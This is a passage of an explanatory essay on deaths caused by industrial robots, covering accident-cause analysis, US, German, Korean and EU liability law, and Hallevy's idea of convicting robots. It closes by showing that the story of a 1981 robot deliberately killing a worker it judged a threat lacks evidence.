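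This method explains more than the other three, but it needs evidence that the 1984 investigators either didn't collect or didn't publish. They interviewed the foreman, but there is no record of whether he knew about the earlier entries. It is also unclear who chose the pole's position and why nobody could clear the scrap from outside the rail. State safety officials had investigated before NIOSH arrived, but Sanderson and colleagues don't report the officials' findings. An analyst who fills these gaps with plausible guesses can produce a persuasive account of management's role that has less evidence behind it than the fact that the man went inside the rail.

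### Did the operator cause his own death?

There is a serious case that the worker caused his own death. He knew he was supposed to stop the robot before entering, because the manufacturer had told him so three weeks earlier and his colleagues had repeated it. The cleaning was usually someone else's job, and putting the robot on hold would have taken little effort. If an investigator can't call his decision to enter the cause, it is hard to see what a trained adult could be responsible for at work. NIOSH's September report recommended disciplinary action against anyone who enters without first stopping the robot, which makes sense only if workers can choose to obey.

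Dominic Cooper makes a milder version of the argument in the trade magazine SHP Online. He wants investigators to separate mistakes from intentional choices and find out what influenced those choices. The distinction is useful because mistakes and choices need different remedies. For example, a clearer label may prevent a mistake, but it won't stop someone who has read it and decided to go in anyway.

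The opposing view is that investigators stop too early if they conclude only that the worker broke a rule. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, criticises investigators who look back from the outcome and point out where people went wrong. He argues that this explains little and may not prevent a recurrence. The MIT notes more bluntly describe human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesigning.

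In *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason gives grounds to expect this kind of rule-breaking. He compares routine violations to the muddy tracks people make across a park when they take a shorter way than the architect's paths. Such violations become common where the official procedure is clumsy and where nobody does much to punish them or reward compliance. The die-casting plant fits this description fairly well. It had a 32-inch opening beside the gate, and the only known penalty for using it was a word from a colleague. Workers often have practical reasons to take such shortcuts, as the section on safeguards explained.

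Defenders of the first view can reply that a predictable violation is still a violation. If the plant could foresee it, the plant could also have punished it, and better discipline might have saved the operator. That is fair, but it moves part of the cause from the operator to his supervisors, as the systems view does. Defenders can also object that if the operator's circumstances explain his decision, then the managers' circumstances explain theirs, and nobody is left to do anything differently. The best answer is that a manager can move a pole once and protect everyone who later stands there, including people who break the rules, while an operator who follows the rules protects only himself, and only while he keeps following them.

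What the operator knew also matters. He knew the rule, but according to the bulletin neither he nor his colleagues seemed to recognise the danger between the robot's back end and the pole. He may have believed he was breaking the rule at little risk. "Behaviour of the victim" covers both his case and the different case of someone who knowingly walks into the path of a moving arm.

Sanderson and colleagues compared their case with four earlier deaths in Japan. They found that all five victims were experienced, had gone in to fix something, had violated a safety measure, and had died when a robot struck them from behind and pushed them against other equipment. They call the similarities striking but admit that five cases are few. It was inevitable that all the victims had gone in, because a fixed robot can't hit anyone who stays outside its reach. It is doubtful that all of them had violated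 a safety measure. In one of the Japanese cases, a colleague started a welding robot while the victim was still beside it, and the short description doesn't show that the victim had broken a rule. The way the victims died is more informative. If robots keep killing people by trapping them against something solid, clearance around the machine deserves at least as much attention as the character of the people who go in.

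They also suggested that workers may come to see a robot as a teammate and pay less attention to safety. Their evidence was that the operator had nicknamed his robot "Robby". People name cars and boats too, so the nickname is weak evidence of why he went in.

Physical barriers also have critics. The same article reports a trend in some European countries towards less guarding, intended to avoid a false sense of security and make workers more self-disciplined, but gives no injury figures for this approach. The concern that fences don't always keep people out is better supported. The September report said the plant's new fence made unauthorised entry "impossible", and the 1986 article changed this to "more difficult". The correction was sensible, since one of the Japanese victims had climbed a fence.

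On balance, the evidence favours treating the operator's entry as something the design had to allow for. His colleagues had already seen him inside more than once, so another entry was easy to foresee. His choice to enter was still one of the causes, but the company had already tried to control it with training and warnings, and those had failed before the day he died.

### Do the methods give reliable answers?

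The cause investigators identify may depend on the method they use, but researchers have rarely checked which methods can be trusted. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, note a lack of formal research on the reliability and validity of CAST and two similar methods. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, make the same criticism of human-factors methods in general. They compared four published analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, which used either Leveson's accident model or AcciMap, which maps causes across levels from equipment up to government.

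Two investigators may also get different results from the same method. *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators* examines how individuals differ when they independently apply one technique to the same accident. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) tests whether analysts agree with each other and with their own earlier results. The die-casting case is a small example of both problems, since one research group ranked the same facts differently in different publications.

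*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of 73 studies, found that even analysts using methods that direct attention to management identified more factors at the lower levels, among equipment, staff and day-to-day operations. Most causes may be at those levels, but the result may also partly reflect what investigators can document, since a gap in a rail is much easier to document than a conversation about the budget. Hollnagel and Macleod, writing for the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), argue that investigators tend to find what they look for, and that deadlines, limited resources and the search for someone liable all narrow what they look for. *Accident analysis models and methods*, a guide based partly on interviews with 42 safety experts, likewise lists budgets and time among the factors that determine which method people use.

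The way investigators write up the cause affects how people respond. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, gave people accounts of an accident in three styles, including a linear one and one based on systems thinking, and asked how they would fix the problems. The style strongly influenced the solutions they proposed. Dekker is a leading advocate of the systems view, so an independent replication would be useful, but the result is plausible. A plant manager who read only that the major factor was the victim's behaviour might well order more training without moving the pole.

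The closest thing to a test of such methods on automated machines comes from Australian mining. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tested four methods on self-driving trucks, automated coal cutting and remotely run processing plants. One was STPA, which applies Leveson's model to find hazards before an accident. They concluded that no method was effective alone and that a combination might be best. A traditional hazard checklist was easy to use and suited broad questions, while STPA was better at finding gaps in the design of the controls.

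This is modest evidence. Each workshop had eight or nine participants, who learned and applied all four methods in one day, with a little over an hour for each. The checklist came first in the morning and STPA came last, when people were presumably tired. The study also concerned possible accidents, not actual ones. Still, its conclusion fits the 1984 case, where a fault tree shows why closing one gap would not have been enough, a Haddon matrix includes the failed rescue, and CAST leads investigators to ask why a rail had seemed sufficient protection.

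## Who is held responsible

Courts can hold only people and companies responsible for a death, even if investigators name a steel pole or a gap in a rail as a cause. A family or prosecutor usually has to show that a person or company had a legal duty, broke it and so helped cause the death. Even then, the law may bar a lawsuit against the party at fault. In the United States it generally bars suits against the employer, so the best-known suits over robot deaths have been against the firms that built the machines.

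### Robert Williams and the store at Flat Rock

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, was up among the storage racks at Ford's Flat Rock plant when a machine hit him from behind and crushed him to death. The plant kept castings in a five-storey automated store that a division of Litton Industries had designed and built. *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily, describes the machines as one-ton carts on rubber wheels, with mechanical arms that put castings on the shelves and took them off.

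Accounts differ on why Williams had climbed up. According to trial testimony, someone had asked him to fetch parts because the system's count of those on the shelves seemed wrong. The family's lawyers also said the machine had been working too slowly. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, the appeal judge Sullivan (1987) wrote that Williams had gone in "to investigate a malfunction in the storage system". Sullivan dated the death to 26 January.

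The two versions of what Williams was doing are compatible, since a wrong stock count is a malfunction and a man sent for parts would also see how many there were. But they suggest different failures. If a supervisor sent him for parts, he was doing production work and may not have thought of lockout, whereas if he was looking into a fault, he was more obviously doing maintenance. The testimony deserves more weight because the appeal was about who should bear the cost, and the judges didn't have to decide what he was doing.

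According to the Computer History Museum's *Robot Kills Auto Worker*, the family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. On 9 August 1983, a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and awarded the family $10 million. It found Litton liable for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty, an unwritten promise that a product is reasonably fit for its use. Litton's spokesman said its equipment was not at fault.

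Litton settled with the family instead of paying the $10 million verdict, the figure at which many accounts stop. It admitted neither negligence nor that the verdict was right. Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, said the settlement was for less than the verdict but did not give the amount.

Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. It alleged that Ford had agreed to train its employees on the system and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on, but had done neither for Williams. If that was true, Ford had a large part in his death. The Michigan courts rejected Litton's claim without deciding whether the allegation was true.

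### Why families sue the manufacturer

Under US states' workers' compensation schemes, the employer or its insurer pays medical costs, part of the lost wages and a death benefit. The family doesn't have to prove fault, but in return it gives up the right to sue the employer for damages, which could be much larger. Michigan makes an exception only if the employer intended the injury, or knew it was certain to happen and disregarded that. A missing fence or a neglected lockout rule will rarely meet this standard.

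Even no-fault benefits can lead to a dispute. After Wanda Holbrook died at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan, in 2015, her employer, Ventra, paid her husband compensation until April 2016. It then argued that she had been acting outside the scope of her job when she died. The two sides settled for $125,000, according to federal judge Hala Jarbou's November 2020 ruling in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

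Compensation law does not protect manufacturers and integrators from suits as it protects employers, so they are the obvious targets. They may have to pay for a death to which the employer also contributed. In the Williams case, Levin reasoned that if Ford had to reimburse Litton, Ford would be paying damages that the compensation law had abolished. Litton could have recovered the money only if Ford had expressly agreed in the contract to cover such claims, or if Litton had been liable purely for someone else's fault.

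Sullivan had also reasoned that a manufacturer has a duty not to sell defective products, while an employer has a duty to supervise and instruct the people who use them. Litton was therefore paying for its own breach, regardless of what Ford had done.

Michigan has since changed how fault affects the payment. Under legislation from 1995, a jury divides the fault by percentage among everyone who contributed, including people and firms the family can't sue, and each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose the damages are $5 million and the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the integrator, 50% to the employer and 10% to the worker. The integrator pays:

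0.40 × $5,000,000 = $2,000,000

Nobody pays the employer's $2.5 million beyond what workers' compensation has already covered. This is fairer to the integrator than the rule Litton faced, but the family bears the cost of the employer's immunity.

### What makes a design defective

American courts mainly use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This test works better for an exploding kettle than for a robot cell, where workers know that the arm is dangerous but may not know what will set it moving. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

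Michigan uses a version of the risk-utility test. The family must show that the product was not reasonably safe when it left the manufacturer, and that a practical alternative existed at the time. That alternative must have been able to prevent the harm without making the product much less useful or creating an equal or greater danger to others. The complaint in the Holbrook case followed this wording closely. It alleged that "technically feasible alternative design and engineering practices were available", according to The Register's *Family of technician slain by factory robot sues everyone involved* (2017).

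Manufacturers have several defences under the same statute:

- **Misuse.** The manufacturer isn't liable for harm from misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable.
- **Alteration.** The same rule applies if the employer or somebody else changed the product, for example by wiring round a gate switch.
- **Inherent danger.** The manufacturer isn't liable if the harm came from a feature that it couldn't remove without seriously reducing the product's usefulness.

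A judge decides whether misuse or an alteration was foreseeable, so a manufacturer can win on either ground before a jury hears the case. But a robot manufacturer would struggle to argue that a bypassed interlock was unforeseeable, because under a published standard, designers are supposed to consider why people would want to defeat one. A supplier may still argue that the employer's procedures were the real cause, as Fives Cinetic has in the Dundee lawsuit.

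### The suit over Wanda Holbrook

Holbrook was a maintenance technician on a line that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Flex-N-Gate, a company affiliated with her employer, had hired the Canadian integrator Prodomax to design, build and install the line with FANUC robots. The line had six enclosed zones separated by retractable walls. During production, the walls were partly lowered so that robots could pass parts between zones.

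To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose to keep the neighbouring robots out. The worker then put a lock on the open door. In a second ruling, Jarbou (2021), in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, set out what probably happened on 7 July 2015:

1. A robot from zone 150 reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a welded hitch. The hitch was crooked, so the robot couldn't lift it and stopped, stretched across the wall.
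2. Holbrook went into zone 150, whose robots had shut down. The wall couldn't rise because the robot was lying across it.
3. She needed to be in zone 140 to guide the robot by hand. She should have left and gone in through that zone's own door, but she climbed over the wall, which stood 37 inches above a platform.
4. Zone 140 was still running, and its wall on the far side, next to zone 130, was still down.
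5. After she had moved the stuck robot, the sensors in zone 140 apparently gave a false signal that a fixture was empty. A hitch that shifted by four millimetres could produce this signal.
6. A robot from zone 130 brought in the next hitch and crushed her head against the one already there. The robots in zone 140 then started welding.

According to the court, the robot was following its program after a false signal from a sensor, although The Hustle, a business newsletter, described it as having gone "rogue" against its programming.

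Before the accident, opening a door shut down only one zone. Within hours afterward, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door shut down at least zones 130, 140 and 150. If the line had been programmed this way earlier, the robot that killed Holbrook would also have stopped when she opened the door.

The quick change is good evidence that a safer program was feasible, but it doesn't show that the old one was legally defective. Stopping three zones for every small fault reduces production, and a jury would have to weigh that loss against the danger. Under the federal rules of evidence, the family couldn't use the change to prove a defect, but they could use it to show that a safer program was feasible if Prodomax disputed that.

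#### Was the climb foreseeable?

Holbrook's husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse. Prodomax argued that it couldn't have foreseen this, because nobody had reported any climbing before and the act was so dangerous. Jarbou rejected the argument. Prodomax's own engineering manager had said that the walls were there, even when lowered, to stop people from crossing this way, which showed that the company had foreseen the misuse.

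Although the wall became evidence against Prodomax, a firm could not easily avoid liability by leaving such a safeguard out. In 2018, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Iliades v. Dieffenbacher* that a manufacturer is also responsible for misuse it should have known about. One way to prove that it should have known is to show that the misuse was common practice in factories, and workers have been entering cells to clear faults since the first robot deaths.

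Prodomax also argued that no design could stop a user determined to bypass the safety devices. Jarbou replied that this might be true but belonged to the defence of inherent danger, which the company hadn't raised in its motion. She compared the production line to a chainsaw, whose misuse is easy to foresee but which may be hard to make safer without making it less useful. She wrote that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, but that this was a separate question from whether the misuse was foreseeable.

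A user's mistake can still defeat a claim. In November 2025, a Michigan appeals court ruled for Ford in a case over deaths that the court attributed to a driver's failure to put a car in park, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Syron v. Ford Motor Co* (2025).

#### Is the program a product?

Holbrook's husband had also sued for ordinary negligence over the way the line's controller was programmed. Michigan limits damages for pain, grief and similar losses in product cases, so he argued that a program was not a product. In a fatal case, the limit was $500,000 before adjustments for inflation, unless the defendant had been grossly negligent.

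Jarbou ruled against him. Without the program, the robots wouldn't have moved as a line, so it was at least a component of a product and part of the design. His negligence claim therefore failed and the limit applied. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), a law firm's commentary, notes that US courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product and that this ruling may be an outlier. The defendants wanted the software treated as a product because that capped what they might have to pay, although people often expect such treatment to help victims.

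By then, most of the six defendants had left the case. A judge dismissed one robot manufacturer in August 2019 because none of its machines was involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. The FANUC companies left by agreement in June 2021. In the September ruling, Jarbou dismissed Flex-N-Gate, which both sides now agreed had neither made nor sold the line. She allowed the product claims against Prodomax, the integrator, to proceed, but did not decide whether Prodomax's design was defective. It is unclear how the suit ended.

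### Regina Elsea and the employer's liability

Workers' compensation protects employers from most private lawsuits, but not from regulators or prosecutors. Both took action over the death of Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker at Ajin USA, which makes parts for Hyundai and Kia in Cusseta, Alabama.

On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in a robot cell. Elsea went in to help find the problem. Two supervisors and other employees were already inside, and none of them had put a lock on the gate. A robot started up and crushed her against another machine while she stood a foot and a half from her supervisor. She died the next day. Administrative law judge John Gatto wrote in *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* that a security camera had recorded workers and supervisors going in and out of the cells without locks over about 70 minutes.

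Ajin had a written seven-step lockout procedure with photographs, but the company knew that people weren't following it. In October 2014, its personnel manager warned other managers by email that some of them condoned improper lockout. In November 2015, the safety manager called the problem "an ongoing issue that has not been addressed by management". He wrote in May 2016, six weeks before Elsea died, that nobody was strictly enforcing the rule.

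These emails matter because, to prove a violation under American law, OSHA has to show that the employer knowingly disregarded a requirement. It also has to show that the rule applied, that the employer broke it and that a worker was exposed to the danger. The employer can respond that it couldn't have foreseen or prevented the worker's misconduct. That defence normally requires the employer to have looked for violations and enforced its rules, which is hard to claim when supervisors were breaking the rules themselves.

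Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation that caused a worker's death. This is a federal misdemeanour, and an individual faces at most six months in prison for a first offence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the court fined the company $500,000, the most the law allowed. Ajin also had to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate and accept three years' probation with an outside auditor. The payment to the estate matters because the family would have had difficulty winning damages from an employer in a civil court.

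The regulatory case took longer. In December 2016, OSHA proposed penalties of $2,565,621 against Ajin and two staffing agencies, including the one that had hired Elsea, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). Ajin's share was $2,515,737. The remaining $49,884 corresponds to four serious violations, two for each agency, at $12,471 each.

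OSHA charged Ajin separately for each employee who had gone in without a lock. The company wanted to merge five of these charges into one, which would have left one penalty of $124,709 instead of five, but Gatto refused. He did cancel four other grouped charges and one further item, and he reduced five charges about unguarded welding machines from wilful to serious. The remaining penalties, including those Ajin had stopped contesting, total $1,331,715. This matches the figure of more than $1.3 million in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023).

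Reports often misattribute these sums. Manufacturing Dive gave Ajin's criminal fine as $50,000, but it was $500,000. The Labor Department's 2023 release dates the criminal case to September 2020, but OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020) records that the court passed sentence on 9 November. Reports also give the number of violations as either 23 or 51. Both are correct, because many of the 23 had three parts.

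The Holbrook figures cause similar confusion. Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reported a $7,000 safety fine on Holbrook's employer and a "$75,000 wrongful death suit". But a claim between citizens of different states must exceed $75,000 to reach a federal court, so the figure does not show how much more the family wanted.

| Amount | Case | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Williams | Jury's award against Litton, which settled for less |
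| $7,000 | Holbrook | Safety fine on her employer |
| $125,000 | Holbrook | Workers' compensation settlement with her employer |
| $2,565,621 | Elsea | Penalties OSHA proposed for Ajin and two staffing agencies |
| $2,515,737 | Elsea | Ajin's share of those proposed penalties |
| $1,331,715 | Elsea | Ajin's penalties after the 2023 decision |
| $500,000 | Elsea | Ajin's criminal fine |
| $1 million | Elsea | Ajin's payment to her estate in the criminal case |

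Ajin's $1.3 million total depended heavily on OSHA's decision to charge for each unprotected employee and on evidence, including emails, that managers knew. No comparable emails have come to light about Holbrook's employer, whose total was $7,000. The difference between the two amounts therefore doesn't measure how much each employer contributed to a death.

### Prosecuting individuals in Germany and South Korea

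On 29 June 2015, a robot crushed a technician at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, and he died that evening. He worked for an outside contractor and was helping set up new equipment for making electric motors. Volkswagen said it was still unclear why he was inside the production line's safety zone. Prosecutors opened an investigation (Johnson, 2015, *Robot Crushes Contractor to Death at VW Motor Plant in Germany*).

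Companies in Germany can face administrative fines but not criminal charges, so prosecutors would have had to find an individual whose carelessness caused the death, such as a manager who failed to arrange safe access or a colleague who started the robot. Negligent homicide carries up to five years in prison. A Volkswagen spokesman said early on that human error seemed to be the cause, but didn't say whose. It is unclear whether prosecutors charged anyone.

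The University of Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, a note on criminal product liability, groups the Baunatal accident with fatal accidents involving driver-assistance systems and a self-driving car as examples of new legal problems. That is doubtful for Baunatal, where the questions are who let a technician into a live cell and who started the robot. German prosecutors could have asked similar questions about a mechanical press decades earlier.

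It can be hard to convict anyone when a death results from many small decisions in a large company. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, addresses this by requiring those who run a business to provide staff, money and a working system for finding and correcting hazards. If they neglect this duty and a worker dies as a result, the Act as passed provides for at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, roughly $700,000. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5 billion won.

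The duties extend to contractors' workers, who often install and repair robots, if the business controls the place or equipment. The labour ministry is applying the Act in its inquiry into the death at Ottogi SF. The Act at first covered firms with 50 or more employees, and since January 2024 it has covered those with five or more.

In April 2023, a court jailed the chief executive of a steel company for a year after a heavy plate fell on a contractor's worker and killed him. It was the first prison term under the Act, and many other convictions have led to suspended sentences. Prosecutors must still link the executive's neglect to the death. For a robot accident, they might show that the company had set aside no money for locks, or had never checked whether people used them.

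### What changes in the EU in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will apply to products that firms put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so the new rules will not cover most robot cells now in use.

Both directives make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it is supplied inside a machine or separately, and whether it runs on the machine or in the cloud. The only software it exempts is free and open-source software supplied outside a business. An EU court would therefore not need the reasoning Jarbou used to bring a line's control program under product law. The firm that wrote the program could also be liable as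 the manufacturer of a component.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products and, for machines that keep learning, the effect of that learning. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if the defect arose after the sale, unless it came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under the manufacturer's control.

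The family still has to prove the defect, the harm and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include controller logs and program versions. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or plainly malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.
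- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect, or its connection with the death, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The presumption about mandatory rules could matter most for fenced robots, because few deaths involving industrial robots stemmed from an obvious malfunction. Suppose a worker dies because someone pressed reset from a panel with no view of the cell. If the cell's design broke the EU machinery rule on making sure the danger zone is empty, the court would presume that the cell was defective. The family wouldn't have to come up with a better design, as a family in Michigan in effect must.

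Someone who substantially modifies a machine outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. A victim's own carelessness can reduce or eliminate the compensation. But the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim merely because an employer or another third party also contributed to the harm. Michigan's present rule is the opposite. The manufacturer may recover part of the money from that third party if national law allows it.

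### Should a court be able to convict a robot?

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, has proposed that courts should be able to convict machines. Most crimes require an act and a mental state. A robot can perform an act, and Hallevy argues that some robots can also meet the mental requirement, because criminal law defines awareness narrowly, as "the capability of absorbing sensual data and processing it" into an internal image. The Hustle quotes this definition from a 2013 interview with him.

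Hallevy would hold robots criminally responsible only in some cases. Someone who deliberately uses a robot to kill is guilty in the ordinary way, with the robot as a tool. A programmer or user may also be liable for a crime they didn't intend if it was a natural and probable result of their conduct. A court would convict the robot only if the robot itself met the requirements of an offence, and might convict the people involved as well. Hallevy suggests adapting the penalties so that a court could take a system out of use for a fixed period instead of imprisoning it, or delete its software in the most serious cases.

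His best argument is the comparison with companies. Many countries convict and fine companies, even though a company has no body and feels no guilt. If criminal law doesn't require a human offender in those cases, he sees no reason in principle to exclude a machine that satisfies the same legal elements.

The objection to punishing robots is that the ability to process information isn't enough to make anyone fit for punishment. Small children can see, remember and act on purpose, but courts don't convict them, because they can't adequately understand that an act is wrong and control themselves accordingly. A robot also couldn't deserve its sentence in any ordinary sense. Deterrence requires an offender that can understand the threat of a penalty and change its behaviour to avoid it. A court could prevent a robot from doing further harm, but an engineer can do that without a trial, by locking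 off its power and repairing it.

The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a company owns money and acts through people who can understand a law and respond to a fine. A robot owns nothing, so its owner would bear the cost of any penalty. Hallevy's argument would be harder to reject for a future machine that understood rules and took penalties into account, but the robots in these cases don't come close. A conventional robot's controller has no internal image of a person, so it would fail even his narrow test of awareness, although he introduces the problem with the 1981 death in Japan.

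Convicting machines could also make it easier for companies to avoid blame. At Ajin, taking the robot out of use as a sentence would have reduced the company's production somewhat, but the supervisors who walked past the empty lock plate could have done the same in the next cell.

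## Do these deaths show that a machine can harm without being designed to?

The better-documented robot deaths show that a machine can kill without anyone intending it, but we can learn much less from them about AI systems that make plans. Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes cite robot deaths as proof that a machine can harm people without being designed to. Their most dramatic example is Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker who died at the Akashi plant of Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan on 4 July 1981. A law journal and several magazines have repeated a version in which the robot judged him a threat to its task and killed him, but there is almost no evidence for it.

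### The robot that supposedly saw a threat

The story comes from Gabriel Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the article in which he proposed three ways of holding machines criminally liable. It opens with Urada's death, though it doesn't name him. In Hallevy's *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018), the Turkish translation, the events go like this:

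1. The robot wrongly identified a worker near it as a threat to its task.
2. It calculated that the most effective way to remove the threat was to push him into the machine next to it.
3. Its hydraulic arm struck him against that machine and killed him instantly.
4. It went back to work with nobody left to interfere.

Hallevy calls this a cold-blooded and premeditated killing and asks who should answer for it. He says the case proves that machines with artificial intelligence are already dangerous, a claim he also makes in *I, Robot- I, Criminal*.

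His footnotes credit the story, including the calculation, to an article by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun in the International Journal of Social Robotics. *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (2009), a news feature on PhysOrg, quotes a description of the death from the same research. Urada enters a restricted zone to do maintenance, doesn't turn the robot off completely in his haste, and dies when its hydraulic arm pushes him into nearby machinery. The description mentions no threat or calculation. The feature adds that most people wouldn't consider such an accident the robot's fault.

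Hallevy added the threat and the calculation, unless they appear elsewhere in the researchers' article. It would hardly matter if they did, because someone writing 28 years after the accident could know what the robot had calculated only from a record of its controller or from the engineers who examined it, and Hallevy cites neither.

### What others reported about Urada's death

In December 1981, five months after the accident, the Labour Standards Bureau of Hyogo prefecture announced that Urada had entered a prohibited area around the robot to repair it, and that the arm had pinned him against a machine that cuts gears. This account comes from *Homicidial robot* (2020), a blog post that reproduces what appears to be a newspaper report of the announcement. Although a blog copy is a poor substitute for the bureau's own findings, the account is clear and specific.

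*From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics* (Honda, 2022), which relies on a 1981 story in The Deseret News and a 2006 one in The Economist, reports that the fence carried the words "Entry Forbidden" and that opening it would have cut the power, but Urada climbed over it and accidentally pressed a button that started the arm. Sanderson and colleagues compared four Japanese deaths with the Michigan die-casting case, and the first of the four is almost certainly Urada's, although they don't name the victim.

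| Account | Why he was there | What set the arm moving |
|---|---|---|
| Labour bureau, in *Homicidial robot* | To repair the robot | Not stated |
| Sanderson and colleagues | He was a repairman and had climbed the fence | The robot was already operating |
| Weng and colleagues, in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* | To do maintenance | He hadn't turned the robot off completely |
| Honda | To check a malfunction | He pressed a button by accident |
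| Hallevy | He worked near the robot | The robot identified him as a threat |

The first four accounts differ over whether Urada started the robot or entered while it was running. They may differ less than they seem to, since a robot that still has power is easy to start by accident. In all four, he goes in to work on the robot. Hallevy omits the repair and the fence, and doesn't mention a switch. Without those facts, the robot's movement needs another explanation, and the supposed threat provides one.

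Hackaday's account also ends differently, with colleagues nearby who didn't know how to work the controls. The robot may well have carried on after pinning Urada, as Hallevy writes, but that would have been because nobody could stop it, not because removing him had cleared its way.

To make the calculation in the story, a robot would have needed a sensor to detect the worker and software to class him as a threat, predict the result of pushing him into the next machine, and compare that with other possible movements. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Akashi robot could do any of this. A conventional arm repeats stored movements, which is enough to explain how a man standing between it and a gear-cutting machine died.

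### Japan's rules of 1983

Japan's labour ministry added a section on industrial robots to its workplace safety ordinance in June 1983, and most of it took effect on 1 July. Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito summarise the changes in *Labor Law*. The ordinance defines an industrial robot as a machine with a memory and a manipulator, which it moves automatically according to stored data. The definition doesn't include sensing, which shows what kind of machine the regulators had in mind, though some robots of the time may have had sensors.

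The rules require the employer to prevent collisions while a robot is running, for example with a railing or a fence. When workers teach a robot new movements from within its reach, they need written procedures, a way to stop it in an emergency, and protection against someone else operating it. For inspection and repair, the employer normally has to stop the robot, lock the operating switch and put up a notice, or else take much the same precautions as for teaching.

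The Akashi plant already had a fence. The repair rule bears most directly on Urada's death, because a robot that had been stopped and had its switch locked would not have moved in any of the first four accounts in the table. But the rule would have protected Urada only if he followed it, and he had just climbed past a sign forbidding entry.

Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito thought the ministry had acted "belatedly". They attributed the growing number of accidents to disorder, faulty operation and defects in machinery. They didn't mention any particular death, so it is unclear how much Urada's case influenced the rules. They also wanted employers to be required to interrupt normal operation during teaching and examination, except for trial runs. None of the measures they described deals with robots that misidentify people.

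### How the story spread

Some early coverage blamed the robot. In June 1982 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, printed *Beware of robots!*, which relayed a Daily Telegraph report that a robot in a Japanese car factory had gone "beserk" and killed a man. This probably refers to Urada's death, although the item gives no name and calls the event recent. The description of a robot out of control is incompatible with Hallevy's story, in which the robot works out the most effective way to kill, and the labour bureau's account supports neither version.

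Hallevy repeated the story in his 2013 book *When Robots Kill*. VentureBeat's *Robots can kill, but can they murder?* (2017), which also describes the book, reported that the robot had identified Urada as a threat "for some reason". The AI Incident Database lists this article among its reports on the 2015 death at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant, so readers looking up the German accident may also find this claim about the Japanese one. The database collects press reports, and an article's inclusion doesn't confirm that it is accurate.

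*A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022), by two Nigerian legal scholars, rejects Hallevy's models as insufficient but accepts his facts. It retells the killing almost step by step and cites only Hallevy for it. The same paragraph repeats the doubtful figure of 77 robot deaths in Britain in 2005.

Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) brought the story to a much larger audience in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, an essay in The Atlantic. They write that a malfunctioning robot killed Urada when he obstructed its path, and then quote Hallevy's line that it had determined the most efficient way "to eliminate the threat". These are different explanations, since a robot that moves because it is broken hasn't determined anything. The essay argues for stricter regulation, and an ordinary account of the accident would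 have supported that argument just as well. But it also warns that AI-controlled robots may be moving from accidental killing to "deciding" to kill, and the 1981 death is not evidence of such a shift.

IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* reports that Urada jumped over the fence and accidentally switched the robot on. It then discusses Hallevy's book.

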